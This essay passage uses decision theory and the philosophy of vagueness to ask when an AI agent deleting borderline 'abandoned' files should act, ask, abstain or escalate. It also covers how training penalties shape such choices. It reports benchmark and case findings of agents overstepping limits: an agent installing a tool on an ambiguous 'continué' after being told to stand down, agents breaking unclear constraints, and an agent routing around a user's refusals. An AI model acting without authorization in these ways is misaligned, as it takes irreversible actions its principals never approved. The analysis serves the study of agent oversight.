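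She can also choose a different default for each kind of act. For example, she could write "archive old files unless they are clearly in use, and delete them only if they are clearly abandoned". The assistant would then archive the design files. These defaults suit the payoffs, because a mistaken archive loses 3 points and a mistaken deletion loses 30. A single default would either let the assistant make irreversible mistakes or stop it from doing useful things that are easily undone.

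### What "true" and "clearly" can settle

Some philosophers can create a default with the word "true" instead of "clearly". Williams used this method to settle the bower bird's choice between one blue object and two borderline ones. He had the bird value only objects of which it is true that they are blue.

It seems odd that adding "true" changes anything, since an object is surely blue if and only if it is true that it is blue. But Williams shows that anyone who believes in truth-value gaps has to reject this equivalence, as long as they reject contradictions and accept ordinary reasoning from "if":

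1. Suppose that a claim holds if and only if it is true.
2. "The object is blue" isn't true, because the object is borderline. So, by step 1, the object is not blue.
3. "The object is not blue" isn't true either. So, by step 1, it is not the case that the object is not blue.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the equivalence in step 1 has to go.

The same distinction applies to prohibitions. Williams separates three rules about promises that are equivalent in ordinary logic: not to break promises, never to make it true that you break a promise, and to make sure that whatever you promised is true. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, these rules give different results for the father who promised not to work at the weekend and takes a long work call on Friday evening. It is indeterminate whether he follows the first rule. He follows the second because he doesn't make it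 true that he breaks his promise. He violates the third because it isn't true that he kept the weekend free of work.

The rule against making a breach true is therefore a permissive default, and the rule that requires the promise to come true is a restrictive one. But if borderline claims are both true and false, the results are reversed. It is then true that he broke his promise, so the first rule forbids what he did, and also true that he kept it, so the second rule allows it. An owner who uses "true" to set a default therefore needs the assistant to share her theory of truth, which she can't safely assume.

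"Clearly" is safer because it depends less on a theory of truth. If it means "on every sharpening", the design files are not clearly abandoned, and that verdict is the same on every sharpening. An epistemicist can take "clearly" to mean "knowably" and reach the same verdict. The rule then gives a definite result for the files even though "abandoned" remains vague.

But "clearly", like "unclear", has borderline cases. If the admissible cutoffs for "abandoned" run from six to 18 months, files idle for more than 18 months are clearly abandoned. Nobody has fixed exactly which cutoffs are admissible, though. If it is unsettled whether a cutoff of 24 months is admissible, it is also unsettled whether files idle for 20 months are clearly abandoned. Writing "very clearly" would only move the difficulty to older files. Courts have a similar problem when judges agree that a statute has two readings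 but disagree about whether it is ambiguous enough for lenity.

The restrictive default is still an improvement, because the files now in doubt are ones that any cutoff up to 18 months would count as abandoned. Deleting one of them is less likely to upset anyone than deleting the design files. The owner could remove the vagueness by choosing an exact cutoff of 12 months, which would return the assistant to version U, where it needs only the log. But the assistant could then delete a tax template that colleagues open once a year if they were a week late this year.

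## When AI agents should ask, abstain or escalate

No owner can foresee every file when she writes a default. If she is available when a doubtful batch turns up, the assistant can ask her. It can also abstain by leaving the files alone, or escalate by passing the decision to someone with more authority. Each option takes someone's time or leaves work undone, so an agent that stopped at every doubt wouldn't be much use.

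### Asking for a fact and asking for permission

When an assistant asks the owner of some files "When did anyone last open these files?", it is requesting information. The answer was true before she gave it, and the assistant could have learned it just as well from the log or from a colleague who remembered. Asking her "May I delete these files?" is a request for authorization. If she says yes, her answer makes deletion permitted, even if nothing had settled the matter before.

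Philosophers use the term "normative power" for the ability to change what people may or must do in this way. Promising is another example, because it creates a duty that the promiser didn't have before. In *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention* (2016), Tom Dougherty argued that we have reason to clear up moral indeterminacy and can sometimes do so by taking on obligations or waiving our claims against others. The owner can waive her objection to losing the design files without deciding what "abandoned" means.

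Anyone who knows the date can supply it, but only someone with authority over the files can permit their deletion. If the answer about the date is false, the assistant may delete files that it had no permission to delete. A "yes" to the deletion isn't true or false, but it can fail to give permission, perhaps because the files belong to another team or because the owner thought the assistant meant a different batch.

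*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts an AI agent's reasons to pause along similar lines. If a user writes "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much, the agent should ask for the missing details. If it can't confirm something about the current state, such as whether a payment went through, it should make one limited check and hand the task over if that doesn't help. If the next step would make a high-impact change that nobody has clearly approved, it should state the consequences and ask for approval. The missing log in version U calls for a check, while the undefined word in version I calls for approval because there is nothing left to check.

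One proposal would attach a policy to each tool that determines which actions are high-impact, so that the model doesn't have to judge this from the wording of a request. The owner could then require approval for every permanent deletion. That rule avoids the vagueness of "abandoned", but the assistant would also have to ask before deleting files that nobody has opened for five years. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios with models from seven families, software that enforced pauses for approval blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions. Its usability was 75 to 92 per cent on the scenarios where the agent had authorization.

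### What a question is worth

Suppose that asking the owner loses 2 points, for her time and the delay. In version U, the assistant asks her for the missing date. If the files turn out to be abandoned, it deletes them and scores 10 − 2 = 8, and if not, it leaves them and scores −2. At a credence of 0.5 that the files are abandoned, asking has an expected score of 3, compared with 2 for archiving. At any credence p, asking has an expected score of 10p − 2, one point more than archiving, and it is the best option when p is between 0.2 and about 0.93.

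In version I the assistant knows the date, so it asks for permission. If the owner agrees, which has probability q, the assistant deletes the files for 10 points. If she refuses, it leaves them for 0. Asking is worth 10q − 2. This value is the same on every sharpening, because her answer replaces an unclear permission with a clear one.

| | Deletion permitted | Deletion forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −30 |
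| Archive | 7 | −3 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for the date (version U) | 8 | −2 |
| Ask for permission (version I, q = 0.6) | 4 | 4 |

When q is above 0.2, asking for permission is the best option on the sharpenings that forbid deletion, so Caprice allows it. Caprice no longer allows the assistant to leave the files without asking, because asking is better on every sharpening. But it still allows deletion without asking, because on the sharpenings that permit deletion the assistant already has permission, and asking would lose 2 points and risk a refusal.

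With q at 0.6, the worst-case, least-regret and equal-weights rules, which disagreed about the original three options, all choose Ask. If the assistant has a single credence p that deletion is permitted, asking beats archiving when q is above p − 0.1. So at q = 0.6, the assistant should archive without asking only if p is above 0.7, and delete without asking only if p is above 0.9.

Williams's objection to compromise rules out archiving but not asking, because on a strict sharpening, asking is the best way to get the files deleted. So people who disagree about whether the assistant may hedge between sharpenings can still agree that it may ask.

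Authorization can also be useful in version U. Suppose the assistant is only 0.3 confident that the files have sat for 12 months but 0.8 confident that the owner no longer wants them. Asking for the date is worth 1 point, while asking for permission is worth 6, because the owner can allow the deletion even if the files don't meet her definition.

The assistant could also ask for a rule. If it faces a similar batch every month, asking 12 questions loses 24 points over a year. Asking once how long a file must sit before it counts as abandoned loses 2 points, provided the owner is willing to answer.

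### Three tests of AI agents

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether AI models treat permission and information as separate reasons to ask. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains an instruction, some background and one proposed action. The model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, similar to the folder example, a user wants generated files cleaned out of a Downloads folder. The proposed action either moves a thumbnail to the trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, or deletes it permanently.

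The 48 such pairs differ in whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo it, or who will see the result. Pochampally ran ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, five times on every scenario. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate at which models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing the action from the user's request lowered it by 78 to 100 points.

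Three computer science students who labelled the same scenarios were less strict about unrequested actions. The share of their votes for acting fell only from 81 to 53 per cent when the user hadn't requested the action. They were unanimous on only 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70 and reached no majority on seven.

Pochampally calls these labels a reference point, not ground truth. But the headline score is the share of scenarios on which a model agrees with the majority, so a model that sides with the one dissenting student is counted as wrong. The models scored between 51 and 73 per cent. Each student, compared with the other two, agreed on 74 to 80 per cent, so the best model came close to matching a person. A crude keyword rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, scored 69 per cent and beat eight of the ten models, though the rule's decision changed in only nine of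 the 48 pairs.

Another of Pochampally's scores compares how often a model gives each answer with the share of students who chose it. If two of the three students would ask, the best-scoring model asks two times in three. This reflects the students' disagreement, but it rewards the same inconsistency as Randomize. A model that always asked before a doubtful deletion would score worse, though it is hard to see what is wrong with always asking.

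Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. The cause is unclear because the tasks differed from the original questions in several ways, including that the models no longer saw a proposed action. Still, a model's judgement that an agent should ask is weak evidence that the model will ask when it acts. When Pochampally instead gave three of the models written rules that settled each case, the models applied the rules with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy, which suggests that owners should write clear defaults.

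*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores agents more strictly. It contains 263 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair differ in a single respect, so that the agent should act in the first but not in the second. To pass the second version, an agent must hold back from the critical action and explicitly refuse or ask for clarification. Of the 17 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both versions right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. Scores ranged from 19 per cent for GPT-4o to 53 per cent for GLM-5 in the category for ambiguous actions, where models failed mainly by acting when they should have held back.

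Developers have released stronger models since then, but greater skill may not help much. Within each model, success at acting on a task barely predicted success at abstaining on the paired task, with a slightly negative correlation on average. Some agents also abstained too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In the folder example, the value of asking likewise depends on the agent doing so before it deletes anything.

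Liu and colleagues assume one right answer for every task. For ambiguous actions, their answer key amounts to a restrictive default: an agent never takes the critical step on an unclear instruction. That is sensible for permanent deletion. But the key gives refusing and asking the same credit, even though in version I leaving the files is worth 0 and asking is worth 4. Three annotators rated 94 to 98 per cent of a sample of the pairs as well designed, which is reassuring, but they judged finished tasks rather than deciding independently what an agent should do.

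*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an instruction leaves out or blurs a goal, some context or a constraint. The researchers rewrote each of 48 complete tasks in six such ways. They ran five models, from the DeepSeek, GPT-5.6 and GLM families, with each of four harnesses, the programs that feed a model its context and run its tools. There were 20,160 runs in total.

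| | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Making a constraint unclear hardly slowed the agents down, but they broke it far more often. One ambiguous version banned clearly secret material but described some of the profile tools as resources for the submission, so an agent could reasonably wonder whether a profile was clearly secret.

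Huang and colleagues always score a run against the original task, including constraints that the agent never saw. This makes every unclear case uncertain rather than indeterminate, because the task designer has already decided the answer. The method works well for showing users what they lose by leaving out a constraint, but poorly for judging whether the agent chose reasonably, because an agent that did only what its instructions allowed could still fail.

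The agents received no replies to their questions, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that waiting can be right. To estimate the value of asking, they replaced each run that asked with the same system's average result on the complete instructions. This raised success by 24 points when the goal was missing but by only about 3 points when the constraints were unclear. Most of the violations remain in these estimates, and they note that agents rarely ask about constraints.

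The design files show how much depends on the answer key:

| | Delete | Archive and report it | Ask for permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pochampally's majority labels | Right if most annotators would act | Not one of the four responses | Right if most annotators would ask |
| Liu and colleagues | Fail | Fail, without a refusal or a question | Pass |
| Huang and colleagues | Pass if the designer's hidden definition covers 11 months | Fail, if the task was to delete | Unfinished |

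None of these answer keys has a category for cases in which more than one response is acceptable. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian object that tests which count only finished tasks reward agents for proceeding without the information or authority they need, a problem they call compliance bias. Adding cases where the agent must stop corrects that bias, but a test could also give full marks to any response that reasonable judges accept and penalize only responses that nobody would defend.

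### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In the late 2025 versions of the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI treats an unclear request mainly as a matter of weighing the burden of questions against the harm from mistakes. A model should look for the most plausible interpretation, try to find missing information before asking the user, ask few questions and avoid serious mistakes. In many cases it should act on that interpretation and state its assumptions.

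This resembles the expected-value calculation, and it works well for version U. In version I, it works only if one reading of "abandoned" is more plausible than the others, and the assistant may have no reason to prefer nine months to 12. Considering the harm a mistake would do still helps, because a mistaken deletion is seriously harmful on any reading that forbids it.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should seek clarification when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous. During long tasks, it should try to avoid losing time while waiting for a person, for instance by making its choices reversible and getting on with other work. It should take special care with destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. In the folder example, this supports archiving the design files and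 asking before deleting them.

If a business deploying Claude gives it two conflicting instructions, one permissive and one cautious, Anthropic wants Claude to follow the cautious one. With this restrictive default, Claude doesn't need to judge which instruction the business probably meant. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat an approval passed on by another AI agent as a report that somebody approved, unless that agent has the authority to approve the action itself. The report may be false, and the permission exists only if someone with that authority did approve.

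### When the answer is unclear too

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a research leader who was discussing a software tool with an AI agent in a university lab. When the agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem, he replied "continué", which in his usual mix of Spanish and English was a filler meaning "keep talking". The agent took it as approval and immediately began to install the tool. Cuadros and Maiga consider the word genuinely ambiguous in that context, since it could pass for a soft endorsement.

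What he meant was an ordinary fact that he could have explained in seconds. Whether he gave permission is a harder question. If giving permission requires an intention to give it, he gave none. If it depends on what a reasonable listener would have understood, the case could be borderline, like the ambiguous words to Mary at the party. A second agent had also told the agent hours earlier to stand down from installing the tool, which was strong evidence against its reading. The agent could have avoided having to resolve any of this by asking, "Shall I install it now?" A clear yes would have given it permission whatever "continué" had meant.

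The agent's instructions also left it unclear whether to ask. It was supposed to ask first about anything it was uncertain of, but also to be resourceful before asking, and neither rule had priority. An owner who wants an agent to ask before certain acts should therefore name those acts in its instructions.

If a quarter of the owner's replies are unclear and the assistant asks again each time, it loses an average of about 2.7 points getting a clear answer, up from 2. That is still small compared with the 30 points it loses by wrongly treating a vague reply as a yes.

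How the agent words its question also matters. When a model in Pochampally's tool tasks stopped to ask, Pochampally replied with a fixed approval of the action. The model then took the action after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only 65 per cent of questions that offered an alternative and 33 per cent of those about timing. If an assistant asks, "Shall I delete these files or archive them?", it can't tell from a yes which one the user wants.

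A refusal can be just as unclear. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. After one interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, an assistant told not to delete the design files could still overwrite them with blank ones, but the owner would probably feel that it had ignored her answer.

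### People who say yes too easily

Asking protects the owner only if she thinks about her answer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group decided on every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participants. The third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

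| | Decided every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Requests beyond the task that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules referred 199 of the agent's excessive actions to them for a decision, and they approved 133. So an assistant that asks its owner for a general rule about old files, to avoid later questions, may well be told "ask me each time".

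Too many requests can't be the whole explanation, because the group that decided every action saw the most requests and approved the smallest share. Yan cautions that the approval rates aren't directly comparable, since the third group saw only the actions that their own rules had sent back to them. The adjusted gap in blocking between the third group and the first was about 20 points. The gap between the third and the second was about 15 points, but it was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

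Yan fixed in advance which actions went beyond the task, and treats approval of those actions as weaker protection. But if approving an action gives permission for it, the agent was authorized to take those 133 actions. A user may decide that travel insurance is a good idea although she never requested it. All 31 people in the third group who received a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, which doesn't look much like a failure of control. Yan separates what the task authorized from what each person wanted, and the rule-writers' results matched their earlier preferences no better than the results of the group with the model reviewer matched theirs. So the study shows that people readily extend an agent's task when it asks, but not that they regretted doing so.

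Salerno and colleagues' survey gives more direct evidence of inattention. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permission requests, 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the true figures may be worse. Attention did depend on the stakes, as 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

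The formula 10q − 2 hides this problem because it counts every yes as a success. An owner who approves everything without reading has a q of 1, so asking her appears to be worth the full 8 points. In the earlier case, the owner would be content to lose 60 of 100 borderline batches. If she answers carefully, asking about every batch yields 600 − 200 = 400 points, compared with 300 for archiving them all. Each time she carelessly approves a batch she wanted to keep, 30 points are lost, so after four such approvals archiving everything without asking would have been better. If she approved two thirds of the 40 batches she wanted to keep, the total would be about −400.

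The assistant can reduce fatigue by asking fewer questions. For example, it could archive most borderline files and ask only about deletions, where Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they are more attentive. Salerno and colleagues also suggest that requests state whether an action can be undone.

An agent could also predict the owner's answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what data they would let an agent share, and built a model that predicted their decisions with 85.1 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 66.9 per cent when the model had no record of a person's earlier decisions, and 10.8 percentage points higher when it had between one and four.

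Such a prediction is a good way to estimate q. If the owner would probably refuse, the assistant can leave the files alone without asking her. But in version I, even a near-certain prediction that she would agree leaves the permission as unclear as before, because it is only information about her. She could change this by telling the assistant in advance to act on its predictions, which would itself be an authorization. Salerno and colleagues warn against inferring such an authorization from repeated approvals, because people may click "allow" out of habit or under time pressure.

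### Delay, and people who can only guess

If the owner is on holiday, the penalty for asking may be far more than 2 points. With q at 0.6 and equal weights on the sharpenings, archiving is better than asking once that penalty exceeds 4 points. The assistant can then archive the files immediately and ask about deletion when she returns.

When the disk is almost full and archiving is impossible, the assistant should also tell her what would happen if she refused. Leaving the files would then be worth −40, so asking is worth 10q − 40(1 − q) − 2, where q is the probability that she agrees. At q = 0.6, that is −12. If she knows that refusing will stop everyone's work, she is much more likely to agree, and at q = 0.95 asking is worth 5.5.

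Escalating helps only if the person consulted has the missing information or the authority. Suppose that in version U, at a credence of 0.5, the assistant consults a colleague who guesses correctly 80 per cent of the time. After a yes its credence is 0.8, so it should archive the files, and after a no it should leave them. Before the 2-point penalty for asking, this yields 2.5 points on average, only 0.5 more than archiving immediately, so asking isn't worthwhile. The colleague would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time to justify the penalty.

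In version I there is no hidden fact for the colleague to guess, and he has no authority to settle the matter. If there is a 0.6 chance that he says yes, and the assistant deletes the files whenever he does, consulting him has an expected value of 4 on the sharpenings that permit deletion and −20 on those that forbid it. Doing nothing would be safer. His approval may seem to justify the deletion, but it doesn't change whether the deletion is permitted.

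By contrast, a manager with authority over the folder but no knowledge of the project can give permission, so the assistant wouldn't be overstepping if it deleted the files with her approval. She can still be wrong about whether anyone needs them, and a colleague could lose a month's work. The assistant should therefore tell her who made the files and who last opened them, or ask those people before it asks her.

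## Assigning blame and training penalties afterwards

Suppose the assistant deletes the design files without asking, and the owner finds out. She knows what the log showed and what her instruction said, but it is indeterminate whether the deletion was forbidden. If it was, she could reasonably rebuke the assistant, restrict its access or, if it is an AI system, have it trained not to do this again.

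### Taking sides on a borderline act

Williams argues that the owner can't condemn the deletion and stay neutral. A sanction for breaking a rule is appropriate only if somebody broke it. In a borderline case, it is unsettled whether anybody did, so anyone who imposes the sanction has taken the strict side, and anyone who praises the assistant for keeping to its instructions has taken the lenient side. When a neutral audience couldn't approve of any option, Williams thinks it is enough to choose one that the audience wouldn't condemn.

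One of Williams's cases shows that this immunity has limits. A broker will give Alpha some luxuries now in return for hard labour, which either Alpha does before she enters the Cabinet or Omega does afterwards. The two deals are morally equivalent if Alpha is Omega, but if she isn't, the second forces somebody else to work for Alpha's luxuries. Williams thinks she should indisputably take the first deal. But the second isn't determinately wrong, so on his account it is still immune from neutral criticism. As with the spoon and the fork, he explains the preference by what the choice shows about the person.

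Bales's point about dominated options gives a simpler explanation. The second deal is no better than the first on any sharpening and worse on some, so a critic can tell Alpha she chose badly without deciding whether she is Omega.

Bales's point doesn't help the owner, because deleting the files is the best option on the lenient sharpenings, so nothing dominates it. She may still have a neutral complaint, because on every sharpening the assistant knew its permission was unclear, knew it couldn't undo the deletion, and could have asked her. If it had a duty to check before doing anything irreversible, it clearly broke that duty. So the immunity covers the charge that it deleted files without permission, but not the charge that it was careless.

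Not penalizing the assistant isn't always neutral either. If the owner is free to overlook a breach, she can let the matter go without deciding whether there was one. But if her company requires managers to discipline everyone who deletes files without permission, she can properly let it go only if the assistant had permission. Penalizing it or not then implies an answer about whether it had permission, unless the company has adopted a default such as lenity.

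### Good acts from an unreliable procedure

People often keep worrying about their borderline choices, which is surprising if nobody neutral can criticize those choices. The worry is especially surprising on the mind-making view, on which Alpha comes to believe that she is Omega when she acts on the assumption that she is. She must then also believe that what she did was fine. She knows that it wasn't determinately fine, but Williams doubts that people care about determinacy for its own sake.

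Williams explains this as he explained the choice between Omega and Beta. She can approve of the act and still distrust the groundless judgement call that produced it, because such calls are sometimes wrong. Crispin Wright raised this unreliability as an objection to the mind-making view, but Williams now counts it in the view's favour because it explains the worry.

Williams distinguishes this worry from ordinary regret. Someone who can rescue only one of two cats from a burning house may feel terrible about the other, but can truthfully say that they did the best they could. Alpha can't reassure herself this way, because it is unsettled whether she did the best she could. Thomas Brouwer suggested to Williams that she may also be afraid to reconsider, because she might conclude that she did something wrong.

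The owner can criticize an unreliable procedure without deciding whether the deletions were permitted. Suppose the assistant flips a fair coin to decide whether to delete or leave each of 100 batches like the design files. It wrongly leaves about 50 batches if such deletions are permitted, and wrongly deletes about 50 if they are forbidden. So it is determinate that about half its decisions are mistakes, though no single decision is determinately a mistake.

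This complaint is weaker if the assistant had no better procedure. A policy of always deleting, or always leaving, is right every time on some sharpenings and wrong every time on the others. Only a procedure such as asking the owner does well on every sharpening. So it would be unfair to blame the assistant for a groundless decision if the owner was unreachable and it had to choose immediately.

### Ignorance and indeterminacy as excuses

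Ignorance of the facts is a familiar excuse. In one of Harman's examples, Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is a cure, but it is poison. Harman holds that people are blameworthy for what they do only if, given what they believed, they shouldn't have done it. Anne is therefore not to blame for poisoning him, though if she never looked at the bottle, she may be to blame for that. Ordinary people also seem to accept the excuse. In *Does Non-Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi found that people's knowledge of the facts surrounding their actions affected how much others blamed them.

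Philosophers disagree about whether ignorance of morality excuses in the same way as ignorance of fact. A manuscript by Maximilian Theisen and James Andow, included in Theisen's *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (2024), compares two owners of exotic animals who keep them in conditions that cause intense distress. Boris mistakes the signs of distress for excitement. Taylor knows that the animals are suffering but doesn't think it is wrong to keep them like that.

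Gideon Rosen thinks that Taylor may well be blameless. According to *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?*, Rosen holds that people have duties to manage their beliefs, such as checking the date on a medicine or looking in the mirror before reversing a car, and that ignorance makes someone culpable only if it results from knowingly neglecting such a duty. Taylor may never have realized that he ought to question his views. Harman replies that Taylor's failure to see why the suffering matters is a failure to care about it properly, so it can't excuse him. Some philosophers who share her general approach make exceptions for people with badly misleading moral evidence, or for very hard questions, where a mistake might only mean giving one value slightly too much weight.

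The borderline promise to Mary differs from both cases:

| | Boris | Taylor | The voter who chooses Fred |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is missing | A fact about the animals | A moral belief | Nothing, unless epistemicists are right |
| Was the act wrong? | Yes | Yes | Unsettled |
| Would more inquiry have helped? | Probably | Perhaps, through moral reflection | No |

An excuse normally presupposes wrongdoing. The voter can say that it is unsettled whether they did wrong, and that even if they did, nobody could have found that out beforehand. So on each sharpening, either the voter broke no promise or no amount of care would have revealed the breach. If a breach that nobody could have foreseen is excused, the voter is blameless on every sharpening, and so determinately blameless.

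Someone who agrees with Harman could object that, on the sharpenings where the promise was binding, the voter resembles Taylor, because both know every fact that makes the act wrong and do it anyway. But Taylor's indifference to suffering reflects badly on him, while a voter can care about promises as much as anyone and still find this one unclear. This defence doesn't cover a voter who would also have broken a clear promise. We may think less of that voter, but because of their attitude to promises rather than anything about this borderline case.

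### What people say about moral ignorance

The manuscript in Theisen's thesis reports an experiment with 251 German-speaking participants. Each chose five acts they thought wrong from a list of 39 and said how certain they were. They then read about someone who often did one of these acts, for example "Nick often eats meat", and rated his responsibility, blame and the reproach he deserved, each from 0 to 100.

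Next they learned more about him and rated him again. In one of the five trials, the control, they learned only that nobody knew whether he thought the act acceptable. In the other four he did think it acceptable, and the researchers varied whether he had properly examined his view and whether the moral evidence he had encountered favoured it. If moral ignorance excuses, blame should drop most when he had examined his view properly but had misleading evidence.

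Blame barely changed in the trials with moral ignorance, falling by an average of 0.08 points, compared with 1.51 in the control. Combining careful thought with misleading evidence lowered blame a little, but not significantly more than the control did. The reduction was less than a quarter of what an earlier study found when participants learned that a wrongdoer had acted unintentionally.

Blame for the act was more clearly connected to blame for the belief. The less participants blamed someone for his moral view, the more they reduced their blame for what he did. But they rarely thought anyone was blameless for such a view. Even for the hardest moral questions, the model fitted to their answers predicted about 60 points of blame out of 100 for the belief.

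The published version, *The exculpatory potential of moral ignorance* (Theisen and Andow, 2026), reports two experiments with 500 participants in total. Misleading evidence slightly reduced blame, but careful thought had no consistent effect. In an exploratory analysis of only those participants who accepted that the person was careful and had misleading evidence, moral ignorance had a moderate to large effect on blame. But only a third of participants accepted both, and Theisen and Andow conclude that many people are reluctant to believe that a conscientious person could be unable to find the moral truth.

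This is indirect evidence about indeterminacy. Participants chose acts they considered wrong, and were usually confident of that judgment, so few if any of the acts were borderline to them. Nick was also sure he was right, whereas someone facing a borderline case knows it is unclear. Still, if people withhold the excuse mainly because they think a careful person would have found the answer, they might excuse more readily when they agree there was no answer to find. An experiment could test this by asking participants to choose acts they consider borderline.

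### Training on borderline cases

To blame someone is to judge what they did, but a penalty in training is meant to change what a model does next. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's actions and adjusts the model so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The developer can therefore penalize a borderline deletion to teach the model a stricter rule, without claiming that the deletion broke the original one.

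Suppose deleting a borderline batch earns 10 points, and graders who consider it a violation deduct 40. If half of them do, the average score is 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −10. Leaving the files earns 0, so the model learns to leave them. With a deduction below 20, the average would be positive and the model would learn to delete them every time.

Averaged penalties push the model towards always deleting or never deleting, and so away from Randomize, even when exactly half the graders see a violation. If the model deletes a share x of such batches, its average score is −10x, which is highest when x is 0. If the deduction were 10, the average would be 5x, which is highest when x is 1.

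If a share f of graders see a violation and the deduction is D, deleting is worthwhile when 10 − fD > 0, or f < 10/D. With a deduction of 40, more than three quarters of the graders must see no violation. That matches the credence of 0.75 above which the assistant should delete files that it can't archive. Training on averages therefore treats an indeterminate rule as an uncertain one, with the share of lenient graders as the credence. The developer may never have chosen that threshold. If they lowered the deduction from 40 to 15 because 40 seemed harsh, the model would learn to delete evenly disputed batches.

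The way the developer combines the grades matters too. Suppose three graders assess each deletion independently, and each has an even chance of seeing a violation:

| When the 40 points come off | Chance of a deduction | Average score for deleting |
|---|---|---|
| One grader, chosen at random, sees a violation | 1/2 | −10 |
| At least two see a violation | 1/2 | −10 |
| All three see a violation | 1/8 | 5 |
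| Any of the three sees a violation | 7/8 | −25 |

Penalising the model only when all three graders see a violation works like a permissive default, and penalising it when any one of them does works like a restrictive default. Majority voting gives the same result as averaging here, but the two can differ. If 40 per cent of graders see a violation, averaging gives −6 for deleting the files, so the model leaves them alone. With majority voting, a very large panel would almost always find no violation, so the model would receive 10 for deleting the files and learn to do it.

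The developer could avoid relying on split grades by adopting one policy for all borderline cases. With the folder's original payoffs, each policy favours a different option:

| Policy | Delete | Archive | Leave | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never penalize | 10 | 7 | 0 | Delete |
| Average evenly split graders | −10 | 2 | 0 | Archive |
| Always penalize | −30 | −3 | 0 | Leave |
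| Leave these cases out | No score | No score | No score | Depends on the other examples |

The first three policies match the best-case, equal-weights and worst-case rules. Never penalizing is the most lenient to the model but leaves the files' users unprotected. Always penalizing protects the files but could make the model too cautious with similar batches that are clearly abandoned. Since "borderline" is also vague, the developer would have to decide where the penalties stop.

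Leaving the cases out is the only policy that avoids taking a side in training, but the model still has to act when it encounters an 11-month batch. It will extend what it learned from clear cases, and where it draws the line may depend on which clear cases it happened to see. The developer also has to drop each example entirely, because removing only the penalties and keeping the 10 points for finishing the job is the same as the policy of never penalizing.

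She could instead score how the model handles the doubt. If asking the owner is possible, graders can reward the model for asking and penalize it for deleting without asking. Similarly, the owner could complain about carelessness without settling whether the files were abandoned. This scoring works best if the instructions also require the model to ask, so that its behaviour doesn't depend on an unwritten rule.

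### Disagreement between graders

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measures how often graders disagree about rules like those used in Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles and those judgements guide training. The study adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude and asked five open models whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For two, including the rule to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85 per cent.

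Judges can also disagree because some of them are wrong. If every conversation had a settled answer and each judge independently got 13 per cent of them wrong, a panel of five would still split about half the time. To split 85 per cent of the time, each judge would have to be wrong on about 32 per cent. So the highest figures suggest that the rules are unclear, but a split on half of the conversations is weaker evidence. Agreement doesn't show that a rule is clear either, because the judges may share a habit. All five, for example, tended to read rules broadly when given no instructions for interpreting them.

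He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the judges agree and highest when they split evenly. Among five judges, a 4–1 split has an entropy of 0.72 bits and a 3–2 split has 0.97. Entropy is useful for finding cases that need a clearer rule, but it doesn't show which way the judges lean. With a deduction of 40 for a violation, deleting files has an average score of 2 if one judge in five sees a violation and −22 if four do, though the entropy is the same.

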